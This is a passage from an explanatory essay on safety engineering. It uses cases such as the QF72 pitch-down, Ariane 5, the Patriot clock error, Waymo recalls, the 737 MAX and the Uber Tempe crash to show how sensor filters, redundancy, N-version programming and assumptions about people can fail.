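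### Spikes that passed a filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers responded two minutes later to spikes in the angle-of-attack data (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) by pitching the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling, and that a milder one followed nearly three minutes later.

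The computers had a filter that compared the values from the three units. If one value departed sharply from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then returned to the current data. A single short spike did no harm because it was over by then. The rule did not account for a second spike arriving just as the 1.2 seconds ended, which the computers then accepted as genuine.

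Airbus told the investigators that its algorithms would stop most kinds of false angle-of-attack input, including a "runaway" value, according to a passage of the interim report that petermcleland (2009) reproduced in *AF447*, a thread on a pilots' forum. The ATSB called the algorithm generally very effective and knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, according to the extract in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. But presumably very few of those hours contained repeated spikes, so the record provides little evidence of how the filter handles them.

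Testers could have found the weakness by feeding the computers pairs of spikes and varying the gap between them in small steps. Anyone who knew about the program's 1.2-second timer had good reason to try gaps of about that length. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident.

### The dilemma of filtering

The A330's filter failed by accepting false data, and ispace's by rejecting correct data. The A330's approach of using a sensor again after a short wait would probably have saved ispace's lander, because the rangefinder's new altitude reading persisted. ispace's approach of permanently blocking a unit after one large mismatch would have protected the A330 from the later spikes.

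Adjusting the threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose a lander's filter rejects any altitude more than 1 km from the expected value. It will catch a false jump of 2 km, but it will also reject the true reading over a 3 km cliff. Raising the threshold to 4 km accepts the cliff reading, along with every false jump smaller than 4 km. If real but unexpected changes can be as large as the errors that faults produce, any threshold strict enough to reject the errors will also reject some true readings.

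The right choice depends partly on how common each kind of surprise is. Suppose a rangefinder fails in one descent out of a thousand, and a failure always produces a large jump. If the lander's route contains no cliffs, and nothing else causes jumps, every jump comes from a fault. If the route is certain to cross a cliff, a sound sensor will produce a jump as well:

P(fault | jump) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999) = 0.1%

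The same reading from the same sensor is then 99.9% likely to be true. Designers who omit cliffs from their model in effect set the probability of a genuine jump to zero, which makes even a very strict filter look harmless. It may be worth rejecting a reading that is probably true if acting on a false one would be far worse, but only if the system has something safe to use instead. The alternative available to ispace's lander was an estimate that was 5 km out.

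Fear of a bad altitude sensor is reasonable. ispace's second lander probably crashed too, in June 2025, and the company's investigation pointed to problems with its speed and an altitude sensor, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. Simply removing the filter would have exposed a lander to that kind of fault.

Waiting gives a filter more information, because a spike in the readings is brief, while the change caused by a real cliff lasts. But the error from a sensor stuck at a wrong value also lasts, and some systems cannot wait. Mars Polar Lander had 50 milliseconds to stop its engines after touchdown. It didn't need a long wait, because the false signal came when the legs unfolded and the real one could come only at the end of the descent. Clearing the stored signal at an altitude of 40 metres would have removed the error without delaying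 the response to a true touchdown. Deciding whether to trust a reading is hardest when true and false readings look alike and the system has no other information to distinguish them.

Software can avoid much of the difficulty by checking for impossible values. After Schiaparelli, Tolker-Nielsen recommended that software reject a negative altitude, and also a change from 3.7 km to a negative value within one second. No real event, however unexpected, could produce either. Engineers have to be careful about extending such checks, though. A general limit on how fast altitude may change would have repeated ispace's mistake, because the altitude a lander measures from the ground below it can change very fast at a cliff.

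A check is also of little use without a plan for when it fails. Schiaparelli's software detected the disagreement but combined the inconsistent data anyway. The investigators therefore called for backup modes that could attempt a landing with degraded information, and thought the equipment on board might have allowed one even after the gyroscope error.

### Plausible readings that are wrong

Filters detect unusual readings, so they miss wrong readings that look normal. Pulse oximeters, which are widely used in medicine, can produce such readings. An oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and uses the light absorbed to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Manufacturers work out the conversion by comparing light measurements with blood samples from volunteers. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the patient's finger affects light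 much as the volunteers' fingers did.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of oxygen in arterial blood. It examined cases where the oximeter showed 92–96%, which would not usually alarm a doctor. At one university hospital, the blood test showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of these cases among Black patients and 3.6% among White patients. In a larger group of intensive-care patients from many hospitals, the shares were 17.0% and 6.2%. The gap was large in both sets of patients, but these percentages may not apply to everyone who uses an oximeter, because the study used recorded race rather than measured skin colour and covered only patients whose doctors had ordered blood tests.

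Repeating the reading with the same device might not reveal this error, because the calibration would still be wrong for that patient. A larger calibration study that reported results separately by skin tone could have revealed it. In its 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to test oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. A test that small could hardly distinguish a modest bias from ordinary variation between individuals. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the agency proposed studies of at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones.

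### How far a second, different sensor helps

The blood test revealed the oximeters' error because it measures oxygen without sending light through skin. Engineers use the same principle when they combine different kinds of sensor. How much this helps depends heavily on the rule for combining them.

Suppose that on each flight a sensor has a probability p of falsely reporting a landing in mid-air and a probability q of missing a real one. If the sensors' errors are independent, the following results hold.

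| Rule for declaring a landing | False landing | Missed landing | False landing if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | p | q | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 2p − p² | q² | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two sensors | p² | 2q − q² | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two of three sensors | 3p² − 2p³ | 3q² − 2q³ | about 3 in 1,000,000 |

Aurora's air taxi used the either-of-two rule. According to the NTSB, either the acceleration logic or the squat switches, which close when the aircraft's weight presses on its landing gear, could switch it to ground mode. The switches made a missed landing less likely, but they could not override the false signal from the vibration. On the A320 at Warsaw, by contrast, the thrust reversers needed both legs to register a load, and the system did not recognise the landing for nine seconds.

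Voting among three sensors reduces both kinds of error. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, and its software confirmed a landing when two of the three agreed, according to an anonymous source in Claims Journal. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter said a backup sensor of this kind might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer.

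Amazon is right that a different design would have had different faults, and nobody outside the company can compare the two drones' overall safety from these reports. But the reported voting rule supports the critics on whether the switches would have overruled a false lidar reading. Nothing would have been pressing on the switches at 66 metres above the ground, so they would have outvoted the lidar two to one unless a switch had also failed. Amazon's later changes also support the critics, since the company says it now uses several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

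The figures in the table assume that the sensors fail independently. Two squat switches of the same design could both stick in mud or ice, and they would then outvote a correct lidar. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one condition makes several parts fail together. If a shared condition makes both sensors falsely indicate a landing on just one flight in 10,000, the both-of-two rule gives a false landing about that often, which is roughly a hundred times the rate in the table. Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer such conditions, but they may still share a power supply, a computer or a software update. The two MK30s crashed within minutes of each other, and the update is the most obvious thing they had in common.

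When a system has only two sensors, a disagreement between them shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. Schiaparelli's designers decided in advance to treat the radar as the one in error. Physical reasoning could have given a better answer during the descent, because the radar was receiving echoes from the surface, which it could hardly have done with the lander upside down. The inquiry also suggested using the radar to calculate the lander's tilt from the vertical, independently of the gyroscopes.

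Several of these craft carried useful instruments that the decision did not use. The air taxi had a radar altimeter, but its landing logic did not use it in that test configuration. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018) records that Schiaparelli also had three pairs of landing accelerometers outside its control loop. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system that could push the nose down took angle-of-attack readings from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

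People can also fail to use a correct second reading. The US Army helicopter that collided with an airliner over Washington in January 2025 was flying above the maximum altitude for its route. According to Flight Safety Foundation, its radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface, was correctly showing 278 feet, but nothing indicates that the pilots referred to it.

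## Assumptions that stop being true

ispace's altitude filter failed on a route that the company had chosen after its main design review, and Amazon's two MK30s crashed soon after a software update. Checks that engineers made before those changes could have been perfectly sound and still have told them little about the systems that crashed.

What Li and colleagues call u, the combination of model, data, real system and conditions, changes over time. Engineers check an assumption A when u is in a state u₀, but a safety claim about the system at a later time t needs

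uₜ ⊨ A

An earlier check supports an assumption now only if nothing the assumption depends on has changed since. Reuse puts an old design into new conditions, and long operation and software updates change the system itself. Growth in scale is a less obvious change. Each vehicle in a fleet may stay the same, but as the fleet grows, more vehicles rely on the same staff and roads.

### Ariane 5 and a limit inherited from Ariane 4

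On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the launcher had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement for the main computer. One was active and the other was on standby. Both had the same hardware and software, and their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

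One routine in that software aligned the unit before lift-off. It calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. It then converted this quantity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded that range, and the conversion had no protection against the resulting error.

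Engineers knew that such conversions could fail for seven variables, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds of flight could not produce a value beyond the limit. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

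The routine had no use in flight because its results are meaningful only while the launcher is standing still. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that crews could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. Engineers kept it for commonality, and the board presumed this was because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

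The standby unit failed first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, because both were running the same program and measuring the same motion. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That is sensible for a random hardware fault, since a healthy copy can take over. Here, Leveson notes, both units shut down as their designers intended. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the launcher broke up under the aerodynamic loads.

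The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference units, so nobody tested a unit against it. Simulations of the complete flight used software to simulate the units. The project had originally planned to include real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified. The inquiry board found that a ground test using simulated Ariane 5 accelerations and a turntable would have exposed the failure.

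Only some people knew about this assumption. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed which variables to protect, but the board found no direct justification for the decision in the source code, and the volume of documents obscured it from outside reviewers. Even the people who made the decision had not fully analysed what values horizontal bias could take after lift-off, so Ariane 4's successful flights were confirming an assumption that nobody had properly worked out.

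### The Patriot clock

The Patriot missile defence system also moved to a new setting, but the decisive change was how long it ran. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the system was originally designed for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, where it would move often to avoid detection and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf it guarded fixed sites, and the Dhahran battery had by then been running for over 100 hours.

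After detecting a possible Scud, the system predicted where it would appear next and processed radar echoes only from that region, called the range gate. The prediction used the missile's velocity and the time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the software multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimal, and the computer cut it off to fit 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), so with each tick the calculated time fell behind by

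0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

There are 3,600,000 ticks in 100 hours, which makes the total error

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated the effect for several running times:

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last shift implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, at which the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift is several times the one reached after about 20 hours, at which the system lost its target.

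Skeel points out that the clock error should not have mattered. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. Write ε for 2⁻²⁰, and t₁ and t₂ for the true times of the pulses:

Both times truncated: t₂(1 − ε) − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε)

Only the first truncated: t₂ − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁

When both times are truncated, a one-second interval is wrong by about a millionth of a second, however long the system has been on. When only one is truncated, the error is εt₁, which grows with running time. Skeel reports that programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate time conversion, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The software could therefore subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

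If this is right, long runs became dangerous only when someone improved part of the software. GAO does not mention the incomplete change, and Skeel attributes it to "further inquiries" without naming a source. Still, the change would explain why such a small proportional error did not cancel, which GAO's explanation leaves open.

On 11 February, the army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, and because the shift grew in proportion to time, this would happen after about 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit. They assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time, and on 21 February they sent a warning about "very long run times" without specifying a number of hours. Restarting the system, which took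 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A correct clock would not necessarily have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### An old rule and a new prediction method

In 2025, a Waymo update made an old driving rule unsafe without changing the rule. Waymo's cars had features to keep them from delaying priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. They also had to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, since children may be crossing.

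In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

The old rule was safe only if the software never counted a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction. Waymo says that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so the previous prediction method had apparently kept this assumption true, or nearly so. An engineer reviewing the rule would have found nothing new in it, because the change was in the information it received. (A learned component can run into similar trouble through distribution shift.)

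Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known incident, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule and installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, it decided to recall 3,067 driving systems. It linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November. There were no collisions.

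With the fix, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. That seems more durable than only correcting the predictions, because a later release could change them again. The recall report does not mention whether Waymo replayed recorded school-bus stops through the August release before deploying it. Such a test might have revealed the problem if the recordings included the situations in which the new predictions went wrong.

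### The A320 flight computers

Another 2025 recall seems to involve an update, though its cause is much less certain. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. It lost only about 100 feet (30 metres), but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which summarises the NTSB's preliminary report.

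On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected elevator aileron computers (ELACs) before the aircraft carried passengers again. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft needed attention. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 American aircraft, about 550 of which had configurations that might need the work.

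The radiation explanation comes from the manufacturer, and the regulators' directives do not repeat it. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order the following July, still calls a malfunction of the ELAC only a "possible contributing factor". *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's accident investigation agency, BEA, based on preliminary American data, says the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened during a switchover between ELACs. Three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computers' maker, Thales, point out that the French account does not mention radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

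Both accounts may be true, since corrupted data in one computer could have caused the switchover. But for now, radiation is a plausible hypothesis from a company with access to the data, and the official documents do not establish it.

There is somewhat better evidence that the ELAC version mattered. The directives removed version L104 and accepted L103+, so the remedy was apparently to go back to an earlier version. If Airbus is right about radiation, the older version presumably coped better with corrupted data. The assumption that stopped being true would then be about the computer's protection, since the Sun could have corrupted data just as easily before the update. However, regulators order such changes as a precaution, so the order does not prove that L104 caused the pitch-down or that L103+ would have prevented it.

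### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many of their requests came at about the same time, creating a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area.

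Suppose a company has 500 cars, and during a power cut each sends an average of 0.75 requests an hour, or 375 in total. If the staff can answer 300 an hour, the backlog grows by 75 every hour. After four hours, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits an hour for an answer. If the power then returns and requests fall to 100 an hour, the staff still need an hour and a half to clear the backlog.

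With only 200 cars behaving the same way, the company would receive 150 requests an hour, and the same staff would easily keep up. The system can fail without any change to an individual car or its software. The hidden assumption is that requests will not arrive faster than staff can answer them, and an engineer cannot check this by testing one car.

Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller power cuts, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. The size of the fleet and the size of the power cut probably both mattered, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed because Waymo's account gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times.

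On an ordinary day, cars mostly need help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out and a company can staff for the average with some margin. A power cut confuses many cars at once for the same reason. The queue may then keep growing, because a car waiting for an answer can block others, which may also need help. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that pictures from the day of the power cut showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could produce spiralling delays, but labelled this as speculation and also considered a loss of wireless communications as a possible cause. Waymo's later explanation supports the idea of an overload, but does not cover how well its queue worked.

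Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests for help, but only if the information is correct and arrives in time. It would also do little in another event that confused the whole fleet, such as a large evacuation, where stopping to wait for help could be the wrong fallback.

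### Copies that fail together

Ariane 5 lost both its inertial units to one unexpected value, and one software release gave a whole fleet of robotaxis the same fault. Both are common-cause failures. For any two copies, A and B, the probability that both fail is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If two redundant copies, A and B, fail independently, the probability that B fails given that A has failed is B's usual failure probability. Independence may be a good approximation for parts that wear out at random. But if A fails because of a design fault and B is running the same program on the same input, that probability is 1, and the backup gives no protection.

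N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, replaces identical copies of a program with different ones. Separate teams write the programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. The usual calculation of the benefit assumes that programs written independently will also fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities, about 3,000 miles apart, each write a program from the same specification to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program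 so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 inputs on which at least two failed, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

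Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one checked for an angle of zero at the chosen point and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision the program used. Knight and Leveson thought it more likely that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification for either mistake.

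### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had no required development method and so had not followed the proper N-version process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found very few identical faults.

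Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They say the 200 tests were only an entry check, and the students had already tested their own programs. They also argue that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published a statistical test of independence, and the UCLA specification contained so much design detail that programmers had less room to differ.

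This reply is one side's account of a heated argument, but its point about independence seems right. The best evidence is a separate NASA study with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and Leveson report that this study also rejected independence, that its teams used a development method close to UCLA's, and that one of their own critics took part in it.

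The critics also argued, with more justification, that an N-version system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its programs produce similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. That is true for an aircraft that must keep flying, but some systems can stop safely when their programs disagree. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper describes a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed.

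Voting can still improve reliability when programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson's reply gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million inputs for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 1 per million, calculated from the failure counts in the 1986 paper. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

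### Repeating the test with AI-written programs

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models and had them write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry check. In a test on a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs by different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

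Their most common mistake was again in geometry. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains the points.

Ron and colleagues found that voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that the technique is useful. But one program produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Most of the benefit apparently came from outvoting that one program, and voting did much less to correct mistakes that many programs shared.

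Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and by less than 30% as much when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

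Even a quite different program written by a second team might not have saved Ariane 5. That team would have worked from the same specification, which left out the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any error. It might have stored horizontal bias in a larger format or protected the conversion, but the specification would have given it no reason to expect such a large value.

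## Assumptions about what people will do

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars depended on remote staff to answer their requests quickly. Many other safety claims depend on people. Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions about what people will do "expectations".

People appear in system models in three main roles. Operators, such as pilots, are supposed to notice when a machine goes wrong and correct it. Bystanders, such as pedestrians, have no duty to the machine, but designers may count on them to follow certain rules. Officials, such as police officers directing traffic, can overrule the normal rules, so a machine has to recognise and obey their instructions. These roles can blur, as when a passer-by with no authority waves cars around an accident.

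### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could trigger it, even if the other sensor gave a different reading. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

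In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. According to the NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. MCAS responded to these false readings.

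Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might act when it should not. Its engineers made a flight simulator move the stabilizer as MCAS would, and pilots assessed the hazard. Boeing rated it "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, permitted these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

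The simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the false angle-of-attack reading that caused it on the accident flights. The test pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the extra force on the column. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts because the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor Boeing's safety analysis accounted for how these alerts together might affect the pilots' choice of procedure.

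Boeing had also reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, for which the procedure is to set two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric controls. But MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently. On the Lion Air flight it acted for ten seconds, the crew corrected it, and about five seconds later it acted again. It stopped for almost two minutes while the flaps were out, then acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every movement, but did not fully correct the last few. A fault that seems to go away whenever the pilots respond is probably harder to recognise as a runaway, even without the extra alerts.

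The severity rating helped determine how strict the equipment requirements would be. If Boeing had doubted its assumptions about pilots, it would probably have rated the hazard higher, and a system that one faulty sensor could trigger would have been harder to justify.

An assumption about pilots can be false whether or not the pilots are to blame. Boeing's rating depended on crews in general responding correctly. Three crews are known to have faced this fault, including one that landed safely, and the NTSB found that none of them responded in the way Boeing had assumed. The crews could still be blamed, since a procedure existed, but Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time, said that the agency's recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

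The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany such a fault, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their aircraft, and the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses and to write them into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to develop design standards for systems that show pilots which action is most urgent, and then to require their installation. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in a particular design.

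The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, with changes to MCAS. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. Pilots also had to complete new training, but the software changes do more to solve the problem because they make the aircraft less dependent on pilots responding quickly and correctly.

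### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An operator was in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the car's software predicted other road users' movements. The software classified each object, for example as a vehicle or a bicycle. For most classes, it predicted the object's path by combining its earlier positions with a goal assigned to that class, such as following a lane.

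The software gave no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crossing. Smart Cities Dive therefore reported that the car was not programmed to react to jaywalkers, but this is a little too strong. According to the NTSB, the software could still predict from such a pedestrian's movement that she would cross, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. Each time it changed its classification, it also stopped using her tracking history. The car's data show what happened:

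| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |

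None of these predictions put Herzberg in the car's path. Three seconds of recorded positions would probably have shown that she was moving across the road, but the software kept starting again from a single position. Its designers apparently assumed that an object would keep the same classification long enough to be tracked. A person walking a bicycle at night fits two classes, so this assumption could fail even at a marked crossing.

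According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The software was designed to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

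After the delay, the car would brake as hard as the software allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the alert at about 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car travels about 18 metres during a one-second delay and less than 4 metres in 0.2 seconds.

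Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was in use. This left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road, with their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down towards her phone for an extended period and looking up about one second before impact.

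The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of the same route. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut back to one operator per car, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of protection against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. This ranking may put too much weight on the operator. Uber's safety claim depended on every operator staying attentive for hours at a time, and the company could have checked whether they did by using the cameras that faced them in its cars.

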